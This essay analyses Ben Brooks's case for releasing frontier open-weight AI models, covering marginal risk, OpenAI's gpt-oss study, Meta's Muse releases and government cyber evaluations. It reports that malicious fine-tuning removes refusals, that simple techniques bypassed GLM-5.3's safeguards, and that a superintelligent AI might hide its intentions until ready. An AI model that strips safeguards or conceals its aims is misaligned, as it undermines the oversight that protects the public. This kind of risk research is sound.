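# Ben Brooks's case against keeping open-weight AI models behind the frontier

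## What Brooks argues and when he would accept restrictions

Ben Brooks, a technology policy specialist, argues that developers should be free to publish even the most capable AI models for anyone to download, unless firm evidence shows that a model is too dangerous. He made the case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, an essay published on 31 August 2025 by AI Frontiers, a website of commentary on AI. American companies had begun to give away weaker models while keeping their best behind paid services, and Brooks objected to one of the reasons they gave, which was uncertainty about the risks. His objection is part of an old dispute over whether to restrict a technology before there is firm evidence that it does serious harm.

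### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the developer publishes this file, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it. A closed model stays under its developer's control, and users reach it only through a website, an app or a programming interface, so the developer can monitor how people use it, change it or cut off someone's access.

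Brooks usually writes "open source", as many people do, though the term strictly requires more than public weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, describes seven levels of access, from no outside access to unrestricted use of a model's weights, data and code. Meta's Llama models fall in between, because their weights are public but Meta withholds the training code and attaches conditions to the licence. In Frazier, Brooks and Patja's *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (2025), a podcast interview for the legal website Lawfare, Brooks set aside the dispute over definitions. He said the question that matters for policy is whether a developer can download the weights, inspect the model, modify it and build it into something else.

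The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given time. The lag is how long an open-weight model takes to match what a closed one could already do. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported an August estimate by the British government of four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

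Nobody can recall an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a file down, which stops many casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. Flaws are also harder to fix. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but a developer that has published weights can only release a new version and hope that people switch. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model at any time but can't reverse that decision.

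Open weights also weaken safeguards, which are measures against misuse such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and banning abusive users. Someone who has the weights can run the model without filters or an account that could be banned. They can also fine-tune it, training it a little further on new examples until it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them.

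### Brooks's earlier work

Brooks led public policy at Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He got involved in the debate over open models when a congresswoman wrote to the White House asking for export controls to stop Stable Diffusion's release, as he recalled in a16z's *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an April 2026 interview with the venture capital firm. He had earlier worked on regulation for Uber, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Google's drone delivery service, according to OpenUK's profile *Ben Brooks*. When he wrote the essay he was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He has since become head of public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German company that releases open-weight image models, so he now has a professional stake in the rules he discusses.

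His first argument for open models in 2025 was about China. In *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill on 12 January, he and Michelle Fang of the chip company Cerebras warned that Chinese firms were giving away capable models, and that businesses and governments that built on them would come to depend on Chinese industry. They wanted public investment in American open models and opposed licensing or export controls on releasing them. They added that there was limited evidence of catastrophic threats from open models.

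In a second op-ed on 6 February, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, Brooks asked the United States to commit to "ensuring that powerful models remain openly available" (reprinted by the Berkman Klein Center). He also pointed out that anyone could run R1 without DeepSeek, probe it for bad behaviour and undo its censorship (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). But users can also remove a model's refusal to help with a weapon, with much the same training that removes its censorship of topics such as Taiwan.

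By the Lawfare interview, published on 9 May, Brooks had turned his attention to American companies. He described three camps: people who think nobody should build such models yet, people who want to build and release everything, and a middle group that would build the models but withhold the weights. He said he respected the first two as internally consistent. The middle group troubled him because its members treat control of access as the main, perhaps the only, defence against the worst risks. OpenAI had just announced plans for an open-weight model, which Brooks welcomed with a reservation. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and others were signalling that open release is acceptable "so long as it's slow or small", meaning some way behind the frontier or too weak for anyone to worry about. He called this the "poor cousin theory" of open source. In his view, it postpones hard questions, such as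 which risks matter and who decides what is acceptable, and keeps the most useful technology away from most of the economy.

### The argument of the essay

The essay turns that complaint into a general case. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. AI companies are settling on open releases behind the frontier and closed products at it. Brooks's examples are OpenAI and Meta. He grants that the choice is partly commercial, but both companies also cite uncertainty about the risks of frontier capabilities.
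2. Precautionary policy, meaning restriction before there is firm evidence of serious harm, burdens open developers more than closed ones. Licences, export controls and liability for other people's misuse are easier to live with for a company that still controls its model after release.
3. Evidence that open models add to catastrophic risk is weak. Brooks cites expert disagreement recorded in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and judges that even the best models give bad actors only negligible advantages.
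4. Many actors besides the developer can reduce harm. Makers of applications can filter prompts, banks can block transactions, social media platforms can moderate content, security companies can fix vulnerabilities, and sellers of fertiliser or synthetic DNA can control dangerous ingredients.
5. Dependence on a few firms is costly. Customers of a closed model cannot properly inspect it or adapt it, and they have to trust the provider with their data. Brooks calls the result "digital feudalism", an economy in which people rent their tools from a handful of companies.
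6. Therefore openness should be the default at the frontier, and restriction the exception.

Brooks's case depends mostly on his claim about evidence. If somebody showed that open models had made a catastrophe materially more likely, the extra burden on open developers and the drawbacks of dependence would still be real, but they would have to be weighed against a known danger. The claim also describes the models of August 2025, so a more capable generation could make it false even if Brooks's reasoning was sound.

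Brooks also asks whether open models raise risk above what people could already do, which is usually called marginal risk. This is a sensible test, because a model that repeats what a library or an existing tool already provides adds little danger. But the result depends on the baseline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can accumulate. If regulators compare each release only with the one before it, every release may look harmless while the series as a whole adds substantial risk.

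Once the weights are public, some of the other actors who can reduce harm are more useful than others. A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whatever model the customer consulted, but an application's filter does nothing about a person who downloads the weights and never uses the application. Brooks lists both kinds of defence together, though his argument is stronger for the first.

Brooks's argument about dependence is conditional. He writes that society needs equally capable open models *if* useful applications require frontier capability. Earlier that year he had told Frazier and colleagues that 99% of those who put AI to use would not necessarily need a state-of-the-art model, but would need something capable, cheap and open to inspection. On that estimate, a short lag would do most users little harm, and the case for openness at the frontier would rest on the remaining few users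 or on a fear that the gap will widen. Brooks could reply that frontier models are becoming part of the whole economy and that last year's needs are a poor guide to next year's, though that is also a forecast.

### The test for a restriction

Brooks argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk, the evidence for that risk reaches a minimum level of confidence, and no less burdensome measure would reduce it. He would judge whether a risk is unacceptable by weighing proven risks against the benefits of release.

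Brooks demands evidence not just for outright bans but for any reform that would "chill or restrict" open development, including liability rules that never mention open models. Princeton University's announcement of his earlier lecture on this, *The Opportunity, Threat, and Shadow Regulation of Open Models in AI*, refers to "surreptitious" regulation. Few policymakers want to ban open models, it says, but well-meant rules can still stifle them.

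Brooks concedes that an open model is easier to misuse or modify than an otherwise identical closed one, and that its developer may be unable to withdraw it if a dangerous capability is discovered after release. He accepts that closed access measurably lowers risk at OpenAI and Anthropic, which can monitor for malicious use, prevent harmful fine-tuning and suspend users such as the Chinese military. He also doesn't think that companies must publish everything. He thinks governments may reasonably restrict technology that was designed for unlawful use or has no other plausible application, such as software for piracy, services that launder cryptocurrency, and the export of intrusion software. Intrusion software fits this rule badly, since security firms use it to test their clients' defences. The exception could hardly ever cover a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses, so such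 a model would have to fail the main test before governments could restrict it.

Brooks wants governments to take several steps short of restricting open models. They should build the staff and expertise to monitor AI, spot emerging risks and fill gaps in existing law, and they should fund better ways to predict how people might misuse or modify an open model. If necessary, they could require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the results with a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and explain in writing why they decided to release the model, given the risks they knew of or could foresee. Brooks considers these demands modest and is impatient with the large companies that resist them.

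His present employer, Black Forest Labs, has tried something similar. *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes how the company hired an outside firm, Cinder, to test five image models before release, using nearly 4,000 prompts designed to elicit sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. Cinder ran the same evaluation on rival open-weight models as a baseline and found over ten times fewer vulnerabilities in the Black Forest models. The company acknowledges that the evaluation could not directly measure how well the safeguards survive fine-tuning, which open weights make easy.

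The essay leaves open how much confidence is enough and who decides. Brooks had complained in the Lawfare interview that the industry kept postponing the question of who determines acceptable risk. In April 2026 he told a16z that many transparency rules were heading in the right direction, and that the troublesome proposals were the ones that "draw a line in the sand about acceptable risk", because closed developers can comply with such lines far more easily. So an evaluator might find something alarming, the developer might document its reasons for going ahead, and the weights might be public before any authority had judged the evidence. A restriction at that point could cover the next model but not the copies already released.

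### Confidence as a part of risk

The essay's most distinctive idea is its definition of risk. The usual formula multiplies the probability of a harm by its size. Brooks adds a third factor, confidence in those estimates, which lets him argue that thin evidence of a very large harm should not drive policy.

An invented example shows what the third factor does. Suppose that releasing a model might cause a disaster costing 1,000 units, and that release would bring benefits worth 20 units. Nobody knows the probability of the disaster. It might be 0.1% or it might be 10%, and the two are equally likely to be right. The expected harm is then

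0.5 × 0.1% × 1,000 + 0.5 × 10% × 1,000 = 0.5 + 50 = 50.5 units.

The expected harm is well above 20, so the usual formula favours restriction. Suppose a regulator thinks these numbers are unreliable and assigns them a confidence of 0.2. Multiplying the expected harm by 0.2 reduces it to 10.1 units, which is below 20, so the regulator permits the release. Any confidence below about 0.4 would have the same effect.

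The objection is that the regulator already accounted for its uncertainty in the first calculation, when it averaged over the two possible probabilities, 0.1% and 10%. Multiplying by 0.2 afterwards counts the same uncertainty twice, and always in favour of release. The benefits are uncertain too, and Brooks himself writes that they "aren't guaranteed". If they are also multiplied by 0.2, they fall from 20 units to 4, which is less than the expected harm of 10.1, so restriction is again the better choice.

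Brooks could give a good reply, and parts of it are in the essay. Anyone can produce a frightening estimate about any technology. The 10% in the example might come from years of careful testing or from a guess at a conference, and the calculation would be the same. A regulator who acts on every such number will restrict many harmless things, and restrictions also hinder research and give power to the companies that keep access. Brooks notes that nobody would accept limits on speech, groceries, electricity or the web without specific and compelling evidence of harm. Read this way, the confidence threshold resembles a legal standard of proof, which constrains officials without specifying how to calculate a risk.

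This is a persuasive rule for institutions, but it does not justify the multiplication, because a sceptic can account for the doubt in the odds instead. If the 10% figure is little more than a guess, it should be given less than an even chance of being right. In the example, release becomes the better choice once that chance drops below about 19%. Brooks could reach his conclusion this way without a third factor, but he would then have to explain, for each alarming estimate, why it deserves so little weight.

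The example also helps show why his proposal for evaluation before release matters. Suppose a perfect, free and instant test could reveal the true probability. Half the time the answer is 0.1%, the expected harm is 1 unit, and release brings a net gain of 19. The other half it is 10%, and the developer keeps the model closed, for a gain of zero. Testing first therefore brings an average gain of 9.5 units, compared with an expected loss of 30.5 from releasing at once and zero from never releasing. Real tests are neither perfect nor free, but testing first still has an advantage because a company can lift a restriction after a good result but cannot undo a release after a bad one. That advantage disappears if a bad result would not stop the release.

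Tse and colleagues respond to uncertainty with the opposite policy. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models, so their view is unlikely to come from hostility to openness. They argue that because nobody can be sure how well safeguards will survive modification, estimates of the remaining risk are less certain for open models than for closed ones, and open models should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise proposes to make openness depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. Both proposals shift the burden of proof towards those who want to release a model, whereas Brooks places it on those who want a restriction. The difference matters most at the frontier, where Brooks himself says that a model's risks may be "novel and unfamiliar" and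 where confident evidence will be scarcest.

In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander advises safety advocates to use their political capital on pre-emptive action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI passes that test, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking with open models does not, since governments would react long before the damage became unbearable. Bioterrorism is harder to judge. Alexander expects small attacks to give warning, but admits that attempts are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the warning might not come in time.

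On this approach, a government should demand a great deal of confidence where the first incident would be limited and instructive, and much less where it might be the last chance to act. Brooks refers to a single minimum threshold, which, taken literally, would require the same standard of proof for a wave of online fraud as for an engineered pandemic.

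## OpenAI and Meta: open releases behind the companies' best models

Brooks opens his essay with two American companies, OpenAI and Meta. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years, followed two days later by GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but was now suggesting that it might keep the weights of its best future models private. OpenAI supported the gpt-oss release with a long risk study, while readers have to infer Meta's reasons, mostly from its executives' statements.

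### The study behind gpt-oss

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but this is of limited use because an attacker can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further, as an attacker might, both to stop it refusing and to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not have built such a model from scratch. They did not test for a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they judged that gpt-oss was far from capable of this.

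They wanted to know whether gpt-oss went beyond what existing models could do, and how much more capable an attacker could make it. They compared it with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a level of danger defined in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

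It was easy to cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though often by a small margin. On further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It passed the expert baseline on long written questions about biological threats but did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

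In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model scored below o3 on every test, and on simulated computer networks every model, including o3, scored zero unless given hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three quarters of them. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for someone searching code offline, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

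They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities that anyone could download, but did not significantly advance them. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers didn't fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But they used little training data and basic tools, so a real attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some had margins of error of several points.

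### What a marginal-risk test can justify

This was an attempt to measure marginal risk in practice. The method is to choose a baseline, measure what the release adds to it, and ask which defences would still work afterwards.

The US government had considered the same approach a year earlier. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found the marginal risks and benefits of open models extremely difficult to quantify, and recommended that the government monitor the evidence so that it could act later if necessary. It suggested watching the capabilities of the best closed models as one warning sign, since open models would probably do similar things within months or years. Brooks does not address the argument that a lag gives governments and security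 firms some time to prepare, because dangerous abilities would appear in closed models before anyone could download a model that had them.

For biology, the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, which they treated as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by tricking the public version. This is a poor baseline for marginal risk. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have published the weights of GPT-5 without adding any risk, because an open GPT-5 stripped of its refusals would be no more capable than a closed GPT-5 whose safeguards had all failed. The Chinese models, which the study also used as a baseline, are a better one because anyone could already download them.

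Like the refusals, reducing the biology data in gpt-oss's training was a weak defence. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources in the model's original training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. So safety depended mainly on the model's limited ability and on defences outside it, such as the DNA suppliers on Brooks's list. Wallace and colleagues warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach the High level. They call for safeguards that resist retraining and for more investment in society's defences.

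OpenAI could call gpt-oss a small addition because comparable open models existed and the company had a stronger closed model to measure it against. A release that set a new frontier would have no such comparison, so the favourable result for gpt-oss is little evidence of whether OpenAI should have opened GPT-5. But advocates of restriction also have a problem, because withholding an American model protects hardly anyone once a comparable Chinese one is online.

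Open models slightly behind the best therefore tend to pass a marginal-risk test, while the test tends to be inconclusive for the best models. This result is close to the "slow or small" pattern Brooks complains about, and a company could arrive at it by following the evidence rather than from fear of the unknown.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases add up, and that warning applies here too. Suppose that models become dangerous at 70 points on some test, that the best open model scores 45, and that a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 5 points. Five approved releases that each add 5 points would bring the best open model to 70. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI's High level is an absolute limit, but a government that adopted such a limit would be drawing the sort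 of line that Brooks distrusts.

### Meta's retreat and return

Meta's commitment to open models was always conditional. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry. He also said Meta would stop releasing them if their capabilities changed so much that release no longer seemed responsible, according to Dataconomy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, interpreted Meta's 2025 safety policy as mostly meaning that the company would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

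By August 2025 Meta had delayed Llama Behemoth, its largest open model, and had cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to keep its most capable models closed. Brooks presents the two together as a retreat from openness. But he gives no evidence that safety caused the Behemoth delay, and Meta's stated concerns were about "superintelligence" models that did not yet exist.

Meta's business was also changing. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue, though a similar release would hurt a company that sold access to its models. In June 2025, according to the TechCrunch article *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its AI work into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The unit released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed product in April 2026,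 though Zuckerberg promised that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

The first of them was Muse Glimmer, which Meta released on 10 August 2026 under a permissive licence. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a model with 30 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights), distilled from Muse to run on people's own computers. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so Glimmer was not meant to compete with Meta's best models.

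A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and is an open version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta had already announced newer models by then. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3 without saying whether it would open the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's most capable models yet, which are available only through its own services.

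Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judged Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to the best models from OpenAI and Google. He called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model at the time "by quite some margin", but placed it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, Chinese open models released in July and August. Meta therefore returned to open weights in 2026 in just the way Brooks had described a year earlier.

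### Safety and commercial motives

Zuckerberg defended the return to open releases in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that society is safest when many people have powerful AI and can check one another, and that restricting what individuals can use leads to centralised power. He also wanted American open models to lead the world. Parts of this resemble Brooks's case, but Zuckerberg promised only to resume releasing "some" open models. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reported that when Meta released the model, its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance.

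Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the risk thresholds in the company's safety framework. Lambert thinks the extra training probably lowered the model's score on a general index of capability by one point. Meta has also given its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases.

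The licence is harder to explain as a safety measure. Lambert reports that a company using Muse Spark Open in its products needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. A large, well-run company is a potential customer and not an especially likely source of a biological or cyber attack. In his essay, Zuckerberg gives another commercial reason to hold back the best model. He writes that because people want the most advanced AI, "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable".

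OpenAI's motives are just as mixed. It sells access to its models, and if it published the best one, any cloud company could offer the same service without paying for the training. But OpenAI also had a specific safety reason. Wallace and colleagues note that it was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High capability in biology. By the company's own standard, its newest systems had therefore reached a level that gpt-oss had not. Brooks could still ask how strong the evidence for that judgement was.

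OpenAI and Meta would probably keep their best models closed for a while even if nobody worried about catastrophe. That weakens the practical side of Brooks's case, because even if governments dropped every precautionary proposal he objects to, the best American models might stay closed because they are worth more that way. His argument would matter more to companies that want to publish a frontier model but fear the legal consequences.

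### How large the lag is and what causes it

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which compares models' scores on an index that combines many tests. For each major open release, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. The best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days by 3 December because no open model had beaten it in the meantime. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

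Raschka counts only models that the public can use. AI companies may have had equally good models in private for some time, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier than his figures suggest. A general score also cannot show how far behind open models are in a particular dangerous skill.

The lag was longer a few years ago. Brooks's former employer, Stability AI, told the NTIA that open models took about 28 months to approach GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Another respondent, the Center for AI Policy, put the gap at around a year and a half. There is no clear trend in Raschka's data since 2024 if Chinese models are included. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. The gap for American models may be widening, since Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind at release, but that is based only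 on Ergo and Llama.

Precaution explains at most part of the lag. Open models lag because the leading companies keep their best models closed, whatever their motives, and the length of the lag depends on how quickly others can catch up. Caution at Anthropic doesn't explain why Moonshot needed 64 days to match one of Anthropic's models. Money and computing power probably explain more of that delay. EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, told the NTIA that funding was the main obstacle, and Brooks himself says that frontier models need immense capital and computing power. Zuckerberg credits American export controls on chips with slowing foreign developers, and complains that restrictions on training data hold back American open models.

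Meta is different because it already had a model near the frontier, Muse Wonder, as well as the money and computing power. It chose not to publish the model's weights in October. If it had, the best American open model would have been roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google.

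## Chinese open-weight models and cyberattacks: the sceptics' strongest case

Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". In his AI Frontiers essay, he relied on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report called AI's effect on the balance between cyber attackers and defenders "unclear", and used the same word for AI's real-world effect on attempts to make pandemic pathogens. It also noted wide disagreement about the chance of losing control of advanced AI, and "no scientific consensus" on the risk of AI manipulating public opinion.

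The quotations show only that the effect is unclear, so they can't by themselves support Brooks's stronger claim that it is negligible. If AI doubled the output of both attackers and defenders, the balance between them would be hard to judge, but an attacker who picked a badly defended target could still gain a great deal. Since Brooks wrote, governments and security firms have tested the hacking abilities of open models far more closely, and the strongest of those models have been Chinese.

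### How far behind the open models are

The main measurement of the lag in hacking ability comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

It began with 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, and gave each model five attempts at each. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, while the hardest eight needed at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

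The institute also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was never at the frontier of hacking ability.

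AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro would not get as far. These are the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs the weights on other hardware may pay more or less.

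The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not imply success against a well-defended company. AISI also treated its network results as weaker evidence than its results on the short tasks, because it had only a few networks to test on. But it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

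### Kimi K3 and the choice of baseline

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before then. Their main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to turn each vulnerability into a working attack, or exploit, and earns partial credit for getting some of the way. The best result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

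The figures below come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Full exploits, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

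Kimi K3 was therefore a long way behind the best American models. Yet it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The security firm Irregular found much the same in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 sustained long attacks much more reliably than GLM-5.2 had, but had no verified success on the firm's hardest set of challenges.

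The two institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. As in the gpt-oss study, a closed model without its safeguards is a poor baseline for marginal risk. Attackers who could not get past the safeguards could not use the model that scored 76.2%, so their best alternative to Kimi K3 was GLM-5.2, which scored about 8 points lower. Those who could get past them already had a better model than Kimi K3, and gained mainly in price and privacy. How much the release added depends on how many attackers are in each group, which the test did not measure.

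The Decoder offers a possible reason why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at most other things. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training it on the output of Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so that output would contain few examples of hacking at that level. If this is right, the safeguards on closed models were also slowing the spread of hacking ability to open ones. But developers can also train the skill directly, and according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai did so for its next model, GLM-5.3, by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

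### GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's warning

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Baptista and Chen report that in Z.ai's own results, the model scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding and confirming security flaws, by 84.5% to 83.8%. Anthropic offers Mythos, a version of Fable without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to organisations it has vetted. GLM-5.3 was clearly worse at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks, and Mythos 5 completed 247.

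If Z.ai ran ExploitBench much as the two governments did, the best score by an open-weight model rose from 24.4% to 32.2% and then to 54.4% in less than three months. Kimi K3 looked like a small improvement when compared only with the model before it.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first AI able to do this. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious actors could do, but that defenders could benefit too. Blanco (2026),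 in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

Anthropic sells closed models and loses customers when free ones improve, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. The developer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, notes this financial motive but thinks the company is right in this case. Others have confirmed part of the finding. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI had already ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in October, Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

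The main rebuttal is about the harm these models have done rather than what they are able to do. Nathan Lambert, whose assessment of Meta's models appears above, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence for his view, since a wave of major break-ins would have been hard to miss. But a month is a short time, and an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with its developer, so investigators might find the damage without learning which model helped to cause it.

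Brooks's word "negligible" may have been fair in August 2025, before Mythos Preview brought a jump in ability, but it no longer describes what models can do for a hacker. It is still unclear whether attackers have gained more than defenders. Joshua Saxe, who founded Meta's team for testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models, argues in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* that AI has so far favoured defenders, partly because it helps them fix bugs in bulk. He also expects governments to turn open models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons through further training.

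### Irreversibility and time to prepare

The sceptics can argue for waiting without proving that attackers are winning, because nobody can recall published weights and waiting keeps options open. Safeguards are also little help once the weights are out. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their safeguards removed, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

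Waiting also gives defenders time. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally capable open ones. To use that window, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August, so the head start lasted between four and five months.

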